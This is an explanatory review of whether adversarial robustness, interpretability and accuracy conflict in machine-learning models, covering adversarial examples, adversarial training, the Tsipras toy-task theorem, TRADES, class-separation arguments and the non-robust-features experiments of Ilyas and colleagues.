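# Robustness, Interpretability and Capability in AI Models: Do They Conflict or Reinforce Each Other?

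## What do robustness, interpretability and capability mean, and what would make a conflict fundamental?

Robustness, interpretability and capability are properties of machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change, interpretable to the extent that people can find out how it arrives at its answers, and capable to the extent that it does its task well. Developers want all three, but researchers disagree about whether one model can have them all. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that high accuracy rules out robustness in one simple artificial task. It also reports that robust image models match human perception better. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen,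 Ismail and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common view that interpretability is a tax on capability. AI safety researchers similarly use the term "alignment tax" for the lost performance, extra time or extra money involved in making a system aligned.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, but some arises because people use the same word for different measurements, so the definitions matter.

### Adversarial examples

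In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph of a panda. A person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy. In the version reprinted in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, the network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

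To make the pattern, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. They then moved every value by 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, in the direction that increased the loss. Such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same.

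An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. One common distance (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single input value; another (ℓ2) is the straight-line length of the whole change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which traces some of the vulnerability to superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The distance is only a stand-in for what people would fail to notice. For example, a small rotation of a photograph can change many pixel values a lot and leave its subject obvious.

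A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the worst change the budget allows.

### The two losses and adversarial training

Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss:

E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss, while E stands for the average over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution. Training for robustness replaces each input's loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

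E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different change for every input. Since the attacker can always choose δ = 0, a model's adversarial loss is never below its ordinary loss, and its robust accuracy is never above its clean accuracy. These inequalities alone don't imply a trade-off, which exists only if the weights that minimize the ordinary loss differ from those that minimize the adversarial loss.

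Adversarial training tries to minimise the adversarial loss directly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) frames it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation. Starting from a random point within the budget, the procedure moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond ε, and repeats. The outer problem is to lower the loss on the altered image, with its correct label, through an ordinary weight update. Each update changes the weights, so the next one needs a new search. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps per update, which makes training take several times as much computation.

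Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation than adversarial training, but it hardly helps. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits, a normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, networks trained on two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, and an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. Noise helps so little because the effects of random changes on the network's output mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up.

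On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger network from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against the strongest attack they tried. The 45.8% is best read as an upper limit, because a stronger attack might lower it further. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reports in its survey of attacks on machine learning that Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 published defences by designing attacks to suit each one.

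### Robustness to ordinary changes in data

A model can also fail without an attacker when its data changes, for example because the pictures are blurred or come from a different camera or a new hospital. Researchers call this change distribution shift. They usually measure robustness to it by average accuracy on the changed data, rather than by accuracy under the worst change to each input.

Training a model to withstand an attacker does not reliably make it robust to natural changes in its inputs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise and adversarial perturbations, often transferred little or not at all to newly collected photographs.

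The distinction can change which of two models looks better. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on small medical images, some normally and some adversarially. On PathMNIST, a set of pathology images, the normally trained model had 88.55% accuracy on clean images and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. On copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar corruptions, the normally trained model fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. Whether adversarial training lowers accuracy in a clinic therefore depends on which images the clinic will see. The corruptions were artificial, though, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training normal models on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap. In one of their five datasets, of chest X-rays for pneumonia, the adversarially trained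 model was not the best on corrupted images.

Adversarial training can also make a model less robust to distribution shift. A model that learns to tell water birds from land birds may rely on the background, since most water birds in its training photographs appear over water. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simplified mathematical version of this. ℓ∞ perturbations tended to reduce reliance on the misleading cue when the training set was moderately skewed. When it was extremely skewed, they helped only if the true cue was easier to learn than the misleading one.

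### Three senses of interpretability

People often call a model interpretable when it yields an explanation that looks sensible. For an image classifier, a typical explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the loss changes with each pixel. Drawn as a picture, it may highlight a panda's face or look like static. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks sensible, and faithful if it describes what the model actually computes, whether or not it looks sensible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computation behind the output.

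One simple check for faithfulness is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods whose output stays the same after this change. Such methods cannot be describing what the model learned. Passing the check proves less than failing it does. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and researchers can only estimate it through indirect tests, which sometimes disagree.

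In a more demanding sense, interpretability means being able to identify a network's internal features and test what they do, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking a network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and checking the hypothesis. Researchers may find that a network uses a method people wouldn't expect. For example, the paper mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. A description in those terms is faithful to how the network works, though few people would have found it plausible beforehand.

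Other models are designed to be readable from the start, with small decision trees and linear models as the classic examples. A newer design is the concept bottleneck model, which Madsen and colleagues extend to language. It first scores the input on a list of human-named concepts, then computes its answer from those scores, in the simplest version as a weighted sum. A reader can see which concepts affected the answer and by how much. No list covers everything, so later versions add an unlabeled channel for the remaining information. The more the answer depends on that channel, the less the named concepts explain it.

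A claim about "interpretability" may be true in one of these senses and false in another. NIST lists a trade-off between explainability and adversarial robustness, but elsewhere in the same publication it says adversarial training produces models that have more semantic meaning. These statements are in tension if they concern the same sense of interpretability, but they may well concern different ones.

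### Measures of capability

For a classifier, capability usually means clean accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. If some classes are much rarer than others, researchers may instead average the accuracy of each class, as Mouton and colleagues do, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

Language models need other measures, because a sentence has many acceptable continuations. Validation loss is the average of −log p over held-out text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical p (the geometric mean) of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. The other common measure is the average score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems. Madsen and colleagues report both. Validation loss varies smoothly and suits comparisons between models of different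 sizes, but it is hard to relate to how useful a model is. A benchmark average is closer to what users care about, though it can hide a large drop on one kind of problem.

### Where a trade-off can come from

If a developer makes a model more robust or more interpretable and its accuracy falls, the cause may be the task itself, limited resources, or current methods.

A conflict should be called fundamental only if it belongs to the task, meaning that it would remain with unlimited data, model size and computing power and with perfect training. The test uses the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error given full knowledge of the data distribution. If it does worse under attack than some less accurate classifier, no classifier can be both as accurate and as robust as possible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a conflict exists in their artificial task. A fundamental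 conflict holds only for a particular task and attack budget ε. At ε = 0, the standard and adversarial losses are identical, so no conflict is possible. If an attacker may change each pixel by more than half its range, Mądry and colleagues point out, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which defeats every classifier.

When limited resources cause the conflict, a model that meets both goals exists, but the developer can't build it with the network size or data available. A robust classifier has to put every image close to a training image, as well as the training image itself, on the correct side of a boundary. This can require a more intricate boundary and therefore a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks that learned to classify handwritten digits well under normal training gave the same answer to every image after adversarial training.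 The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew. The amount of data also matters, but more data can either ease or worsen the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on digits when training images were few and reduced it when they were plentiful.

The remaining possibility is that the resources suffice but training fails to find the good model. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected something like this in 2014. Designers favour near-linear networks because they are easy to train, but near-linearity also lets many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. A large enough network can represent a function that resists attack, but training may not find it. The group suggested that better optimisation methods might eventually remove this tension between ease of training and robustness.

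Telling these causes apart takes different kinds of evidence. If the trade-off shrinks as data, size or compute grow under the same method, limited resources were at least part of the problem. If a new method shrinks it with the same resources, the old method was at least part of the problem. A single model that achieves the best possible result on both goals would refute a task-level conflict, but only a proof can establish one, however many attempts to build such a model fail. People are accurate and hard to fool with invisible noise, but they don't clearly disprove a conflict. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below the models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore.

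### Correlation across models and the frontier at a fixed budget

NIST recommends comparing models on a plot with accuracy on one axis and adversarial robustness on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable combinations where improving one goal must worsen the other. A model short of the frontier can improve on one goal without worsening the other. Which combinations are achievable depends on how much the developer can spend, and overlooking this causes a lot of confusion. The four invented models below all went through adversarial training, with different weights on clean and robust accuracy.

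| Invented model | Training budget | Emphasis | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Clean | 80% | 40% |
| B | Small | Robust | 76% | 46% |
| C | Large | Clean | 92% | 60% |
| D | Large | Robust | 88% | 66% |

Across the four models, clean and robust accuracy rise together, with a correlation of about 0.82. Moving from A to D improves both scores because D has a larger training budget. At either budget, however, gaining six points of robust accuracy means losing four points of clean accuracy. One researcher can therefore correctly find a positive correlation across published models while another correctly finds a trade-off when retraining a fixed network. Because the trade-off is the same at both budgets in this table, extra resources over that range improve the achievable scores without easing the conflict.

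Taori and colleagues met the same problem with real models and distribution shift. Among 78 ImageNet models with standard training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on a newly collected one almost perfectly. This pattern is common, but *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that for some shifts the two accuracies move in opposite directions. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues measure effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds what the trend predicts from its standard accuracy. They also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data when a developer applies a given technique to a given model.

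The two measures can have opposite signs. One of their tests scores a model by its worst prediction among neighbouring frames of a video. On this test, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 percentage points above the trend, meaning that they did better than their reduced standard accuracy would predict. But relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for those built on ResNet-50, a standard design, meaning that they did worse than a ResNet-50 without the robust training.

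## Can a task make it impossible to be both accurate and robust?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a task can make it impossible for a model to be both accurate and robust, using an example simple enough to work through by hand. Researchers still disagree about whether photographs and other real data resemble that example.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε.

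With d = 10,000, η = 0.03, p = 0.95 and ε = 0.06, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average's sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.06y from every weak feature. The average then has mean −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its sign is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

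The Bayes-optimal classifier weighs both kinds of feature. With these numbers, the weak features dominate, so it is even more accurate than the averaging classifier on clean inputs and nearly as inaccurate under attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Bayes-optimal | 99.95% | 0.6% |

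The conflict depends heavily on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could move each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still have mean 0.02y and would be right about 97.7% of the time. It would then beat the strong feature both with and without the attack. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies only when ε is at least 2η, which is large enough for the attacker to make one class's weak features look like the other's.

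### Why no classifier escapes

Under that condition, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves, so the bound is tight there.

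The proof depends on inputs whose strong feature disagrees with their weak features. These make up 5% of clean inputs, where a classifier should rely on the weak features, and 95% of attacked inputs, where it should rely on the strong one. But the classifier can't tell the two cases apart, because an attacked input of this kind with label +1 has exactly the same distribution as a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong.

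A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature at most one time in five on the 5% of inputs where that feature points to the wrong label. It must then also follow the strong feature at most one time in five after the attack, which limits its accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

This leaves out inputs on which all the features agree. To cover them, let q be how often the classifier follows the strong feature when the features disagree, and s how often it contradicts all of them when they agree. Then:

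- clean error = (1 − p)q + ps
- accuracy after the attack = pq + (1 − p)s

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pq + p²s/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, this is at least the accuracy after the attack, which proves the bound.

The argument doesn't depend on the training data, the network or the training method, so more data or a larger model can't help. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, because the same shift works against every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

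Robust training finds the 95% solution in this task. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard kind of linear classifier and slightly larger η, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both accuracies. The developer can choose either result, but can't get 99% on both measures.

### Does the attack change the right answer?

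In this example, the attack makes an input labelled +1 look like a member of the other class. Someone who knew the distribution would typically put the odds at about three million to one in favour of −1. Robust accuracy still counts +1 as the correct answer, because that was the label before the attack.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes perturbations that change an input's true class from those that don't. Liu also distinguishes scoring against the original label from scoring against the altered input's label. Liu warns that papers using different definitions can seem to contradict each other when they don't. If the toy task's classifiers were instead scored against the most likely label of the altered input, the Bayes-optimal classifier would always be right and the conflict would disappear.

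The usual scoring makes more sense for photographs, because a person looking at the altered panda still sees a panda. The theorem is therefore relevant to photographs only if they contain many weak patterns that predict the label and that people ignore. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

Some researchers propose changing the definition of robustness. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes requiring a classifier to keep the same answer around an input only as far as a suitable Bayes-optimal classifier does. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) similarly looks for the most robust classifier among those with Bayes-optimal accuracy, with a larger protected region wherever the classes are further apart. These definitions avoid the conflict by requiring less robustness, which may not be enough in practice. In the toy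 task, the Bayes-optimal answer typically stays the same only under changes of up to a little over 0.03, so a developer who expects changes of 0.06 still has to give up accuracy.

### Errors near the boundary

A conflict doesn't require noisy labels or overlapping classes. To see why, it helps to split robust error (one minus robust accuracy) into two parts, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) did in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

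robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attacker can push across its decision boundary, because they lie within ε of it. In the toy task, the strong-feature classifier has 5% natural error and no boundary error. The classifier that averages the weak features has about 0.1% natural error and about 99.7% boundary error.

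The equation holds for every classifier, so there is a trade-off only if reducing natural error forces the boundary closer to the data. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this happens, in which the line from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width ε, labeled alternately negative and positive. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the strips exactly and has no natural error. But every point lies within ε of a strip with the opposite label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and 50% robust error, which is the lowest robust error possible.

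Position completely determines the label in this example, unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Accuracy and robustness conflict here only because the strips are too narrow for the perturbation budget.

Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, with a weight set by the developer. The penalty is based on the largest difference between the network's output on an input and its output on any altered version within the budget. In the strip example, a very small weight leads to the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a very large weight leads to the classifier that always outputs "positive".

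### How far later theorems extend the conflict

The task of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature and thousands of identical weak ones. Researchers have since found conflicts between accuracy and robustness in more ordinary settings, though usually still with normally distributed data.

One source of conflict is that some features are noisier than others. Suppose a task has two independent features, one with mean y and variance 1, and the other with mean 0.1y and variance 0.01. The small feature is just as informative as the large one because its mean and standard deviation are both ten times smaller. The most accurate linear classifier therefore gives the small feature ten times the weight of the large one, which lets an attacker change the output by slightly changing the small feature. Against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.51, the best robust classifier gives the large feature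 about five times the weight of the small one. Clean accuracy falls from 92.1% to 84.6%, while robust accuracy rises from 1.4% to 69.1%.

Kumano (2026) proves a general version of this in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. The paper studies a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that classifies a new case using labelled examples in its input, without any change to the network's weights. For classes with mean ±μ and covariance matrix Σ, the best ordinary classifier uses weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. The best robust one uses (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with how much the attacker can change the input. If the features are independent, the robust classifier divides each feature's mean by its variance plus τ, instead of by its variance alone.

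If every feature that carries information has the same variance, adding τ rescales all the weights equally and does not reduce accuracy. If the variances differ, adversarial training keeps the transformer below the best clean accuracy at any positive budget that the theorem covers, even with unlimited training tasks and examples per task. So accuracy and robustness usually conflict in this family of tasks. The theorem assumes normally distributed classes, a mean and covariance that all the tasks share up to a rotation, enough layers, and an attacker too weak to cancel the difference between the class means.

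Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on real images. On two-class problems from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. The drop in clean accuracy fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because limited data or an imperfect training method could also cause it.

Unequal class sizes can also cause a conflict. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives optimal robust classifiers for two and three normally distributed classes, and finds that the trade-off grows as the classes become less balanced. In a one-dimensional example, 90% of inputs belong to a class with mean −1 and 10% to a class with mean +1, both with standard deviation 1. The most accurate boundary is at about 1.1. An attacker who can shift each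 input by up to 0.5 in effect moves the means to −0.5 and +0.5, which moves the best boundary to about 2.2. Clean accuracy drops only from 93.0% to 91.1%, but the share of the rare class classified correctly drops from 46% to 12%. If the classes were equal in size, the best boundary would be at zero with or without the attacker, and there would be no conflict.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, drops the assumption of a particular distribution. For squared-error regression, and for classifiers that output probabilities, the bound is

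R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ ⅙ × max{ S_ε(f), N }

Here R is the ordinary expected loss of a predictor f, and R_ε is its adversarial loss. S_ε is the predictor's sharpness, which is the largest change in output that the attacker can cause, squared and then averaged over inputs. N is the label noise, measured by the expected squared difference between two labels drawn independently for the same input. Noise raises the minimum for every predictor, so the conflict comes from the sharpness term. If every nearly optimal predictor is sharp, robustness requires giving up some accuracy.

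That is a strong assumption, and Bahmani leaves open whether it holds for images. The condition is easier to interpret in linear regression. With uncorrelated features of equal variance, a model cannot be robust without a serious loss of accuracy once the attacker can change the prediction by much more than the noise does. If the attacker can change every feature and the signal-to-noise ratio is high but fixed, this happens at attack budgets well above 1/√d. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task are also on the scale of 1/√d. For simple counts of classification errors, Bahmani's bound adds little, because the decomposition into natural and boundary error already implies that robust error is at least the share of inputs within ε of the boundary.

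Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound the distance between the decision boundaries of the robust and Bayes-optimal classifiers. If the classifier can be complex enough, this distance is at most of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes-optimal boundary is. A small ε therefore moves the boundary only a little, but the loss of accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries. In some tasks, several classifiers tie for the best robust accuracy. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) points out that choosing carefully among them could reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

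A different kind of theorem concerns limited data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies a range of attack budgets where no single learning method can approach both the best clean error and the best robust error at the fastest possible rates as the training set grows. This conflict concerns how fast a method can learn, so a classifier that does well on both may still exist.

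### The reply from separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the conflict is not inherent in image classification. Its co-authors include Hongyang Zhang, who was also lead author on the TRADES paper.

Their argument depends on the distance between classes. A task is r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues measured this separation in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes. The distances below are for the closest pair of images with different labels.

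| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

All of these distances are more than twice the budget. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart, almost seven times the budget of 0.031.

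Yang and colleagues then prove that any r-separated task has a classifier that is perfectly accurate, even under attacks of size up to r. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves the input by less than r, each distance changes by less than r. The input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the classifier gives the same answer.

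With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, which leaves plenty of room for a boundary between the classes.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the two proofs make opposite assumptions about whether the classes are separated. A normal distribution covers every real value, so in the toy task any set of weak-feature values can occur with either label, and so can either value of the strong feature. The classes therefore overlap completely, and the distance between them is zero. Zhang and colleagues' strips touch without overlapping, which also makes the distance zero. In the benchmark datasets, however, no two images with different labels are that close, apart from a few that Yang and colleagues set aside.

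### What the measured distances leave open

Three of SVHN's 73,257 training images were set aside, including two copies of one picture, one labelled 1 and the other 5. Restricted ImageNet contained two very noisy images and three pictures that each appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. No classifier can be right about both copies of such a picture, but there are too few of these images to affect accuracy much.

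A more serious problem is generalizing from a sample of images to the distribution behind it. A distance of 0.212 means only that at least one of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image differs by that much, which is true of almost any two photographs, whatever they show. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels as a control, the closest differently labelled pair in the training set was still 0.125 apart, and the closest test and training images were 0.098 apart. Both distances are above 0.062, twice the budget. MNIST with random labels also passed this test. Yet no classifier can predict random labels for new images better than by guessing.

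A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' toy task would also pass. In a sample of 50,000 inputs drawn with the numbers used above, two inputs with opposite labels would be within 2ε = 0.12 of each other only if all 10,000 of their weak features differed by less than 0.12. The chance of that is about 7% for a single feature and effectively zero for all of them. The closest pair with opposite labels would be more than 4 apart. The sample would look extremely well separated, but the 19% limit would still apply to any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on new inputs.

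Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution unless the samples are representative of where each class can occur. They still expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets, because they think close images with different labels are too rare to appear there. The toy task is a counterexample, since close pairs would be missing from its test sets too, but a classifier chosen before seeing the test set would still face the trade-off.

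How people label images gives a better reason to expect separation. If every version of a photograph within the budget still clearly shows a cat, and the correct label is whatever a careful person would see, then that person's judgement is an accurate and robust classifier. This reasoning works for clear photographs and small budgets, but not for blurry or ambiguous images, or where the label depends on something that isn't visible in the picture. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that the irreducible error in such cases also limits how much robustness anyone can guarantee. Accuracy and robustness could therefore be compatible on most of a dataset's images and conflict on the rest.

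Even if the classes are separated, the proof only shows that a good classifier exists. That classifier needs the distance to every possible cat and dog, but a developer has only the training images. Classifying by the nearest training image can fail because r-separation doesn't limit how far apart members of the same class can be. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes this as a misalignment problem, in which an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to any other example of its own class.

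Yang and colleagues checked that ordinary networks can represent a suitable function by training them with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy against the attack they used. The results on MNIST and SVHN were almost as high. The networks are therefore large enough to fit these particular images both accurately and robustly. But the training included the test images and their labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether training can find a function that works on new images.

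## Do image classifiers rely on predictive patterns that people cannot see?

Photographs contain faint predictive patterns that people ignore, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' toy task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong to people and matched only such faint patterns. The networks then classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The share of classifiers' vulnerability to attack that these patterns explain depends partly on how large a change the attacker may make.

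### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. With a label y of +1 or −1, the definitions are:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with the minimum over all changes δ that the attacker may make.
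- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

An attacker can therefore make a non-robust feature predict the wrong label. The toy task of Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust features. With the numbers used earlier, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, and the rescaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95. An attack of size 0.06 lowers these values to 0.84 and −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor the strong feature.

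### A training set built from a robust model

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list such features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

1. Show the robust network a training image, say of a dog, and record the activations in its last layer before the output.
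2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label. Suppose it shows a ship.
3. Adjust the ship image's pixels over 1,000 steps so that its activations come as close as possible to the dog's.
4. Add the result to a new training set with the label "dog".

Adjusting the ship image should leave the patterns that the robust network ignores roughly unchanged. If it does, those patterns don't predict "dog", because the starting image was chosen at random.

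Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they used the same procedure to build another training set from the activations of a normally trained network. The attacks below use the ℓ2 distance.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
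| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the normal network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that training on processed images, or on images that imitate some network's activations, is not enough to produce robustness. The results also held for new networks with a different architecture from the original, so the images weren't simply encoding the robust network's weights. To check that the attack wasn't too weak, Ilyas and colleagues ran it for up to 2,500 steps and tried another attack. Accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet but published those accuracies only as a chart.

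Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network with the right training images. The gap between 48% and 82% is still large. Part of it comes from the difference between processed and ordinary images, since robust accuracy was 62.49% on test images processed in the same way as the training images. Part comes from overfitting, since robust accuracy was 77.33% on the training images.

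### Training sets whose labels look wrong

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues assigned each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one, so that every dog gets the target "frog". They added a small perturbation to each image that made a normally trained network output the target, then labelled the image with that target. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

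| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is lower but more informative. In that training set, every image that looks like a dog is labeled "frog", so a network that learned from visible content would label test dogs as frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, 16.2% of the time. It had mostly learned from the perturbations, even though visible patterns also predicted the training labels.

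Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline is higher on Restricted ImageNet, where always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in it are kinds of dog. But training would not have pushed the fixed-target network toward that answer, since every dog in its training set had another class's label.

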